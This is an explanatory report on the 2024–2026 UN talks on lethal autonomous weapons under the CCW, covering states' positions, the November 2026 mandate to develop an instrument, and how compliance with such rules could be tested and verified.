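A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met formally for 30 days from 2024 to 2026 to discuss the elements of a possible instrument. *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (Reaching Critical Will, 2025) reports that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would have required states to destroy weapons that can't comply with the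 law of war once states no longer needed them for training or countermeasures.

The July 2026 draft was more useful for testing weapons. According to the Red Cross's comments on the draft (ICRC, 2026), it prohibited weapons whose effects in an attack users can't anticipate and limit. It also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and listed specific measures for exercising human control.

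The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after several states had demanded changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among them. The report no longer mentions the four properties, the design and development of weapons, or ethical considerations. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained at a meeting the following week that the report also failed to recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate or limit.

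The report does include an agreed description of an autonomous weapon, which the group had failed to reach for years. In a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explains that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A Patriot battery would therefore probably count even while its crew kept the automatic mode switched off. A weapon is excluded if people have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a formation they have identified, but included if they choose only a category and the weapon picks the objects. The US directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in a similar way. Programs that only list targets, such as Lavender, would most likely fall outside the description.

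The group also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Italy understood the text to mean that people may exercise it directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase shouldn't mean constant direct control at every phase. If indirect control is enough, a commander who sets an area and a type of target might comply while using a level 5 weapon, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would ban.

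### The votes and the November conference

At the September meeting most governments praised the report and disagreed about what should follow. With the proposals they made later, their positions were roughly these:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Several more years of technical discussion, voluntary exchanges about national practice and optional guidelines |
| Russia | No new prohibitions or restrictions, with each state choosing its own form of human control |
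| China | Continued development of rules within the convention, under a mandate that everyone accepts |
| India | Enough time for further discussion, and no stigma on the technology or obstacles to legitimate research |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Formal negotiations on a binding instrument |

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports the last group's proposal. France was willing to negotiate but ready to accept less, and Britain wanted a mandate with broad support.

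On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, in which every UN member has a seat, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, adopted in December 2023 by 152 votes to four, and India had voted against it. That resolution was easier to support because it mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

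An "instrument" can be voluntary, so the 163 votes may include governments that don't want a treaty. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, or 55 percent of its members. Khaama Press reported that the number of states in favour was around 100 by November.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. It considered a proposal by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, for 30 days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, KPBS reports, and the United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines. At about 4:30 on Saturday morning, the delegates announced a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should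 be binding. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Both views have merit. The group now has a mandate to produce an instrument, when before it could only formulate elements of one, but any party can still block the result in 2028. The states most opposed to binding rules also include some of those best able to build the weapons.

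Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently withdrawn. Singapore warned in September that binding rules would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also opposed moving them outside the convention. A treaty that only some countries join could still limit what its members build and sell, but it would do little to protect people attacked by a country outside it.

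### Whether anyone could verify the rules

Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only by a few software files. An army could show inspectors a drone that needs a pilot for every attack, then install different software the next day. Because the agreed description depends on capability, inspectors would have to examine the software. Türkiye has stated that the report shouldn't require anyone to share source code or training data. Governments also have a military reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knows which objects confuse a classifier can use them as decoys.

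Reliability is easier to measure, at least for an army testing its own weapons. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. For less than once in 10,000, they need about 30,000. The result holds only for conditions like those in the test, and a substantial software update may require repeating the trials. France listed the technical characteristics of tests and the legal review of modified weapons among the matters the expert group still has to settle.

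Inspectors could use logs to check whether a person approved each attack. If 5 percent of a large number of attacks lacked human approval, a random sample of 60 logs would include at least one such case about 95 percent of the time. Even a small inspectorate could easily review that many. But a log shows only that someone pressed a button. To find out whether approvers catch mistakes, inspectors would need the army's permission to test the approvers with known errors.

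Limits on target type, area and duration are easier to check after an attack than the other rules now under discussion, because the weapon can record its settings, route and what it hit. Compliance with "context-appropriate" control is the hardest to check, because the army can always argue about the context. Both checks require reliable records, but the states removed traceability from the text in September. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how much people were involved in an attack.

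If the group restores traceability, armies could lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of each log with a neutral body soon after the attack. Inspectors could then detect later changes without seeing the log in advance. They would have more trouble finding an attack that an army never logged. For large missiles, they could compare the logs with the numbers bought and left in storage. This would be harder for small drones, because they are cheap, armies lose them constantly, and soldiers can assemble more near the front.
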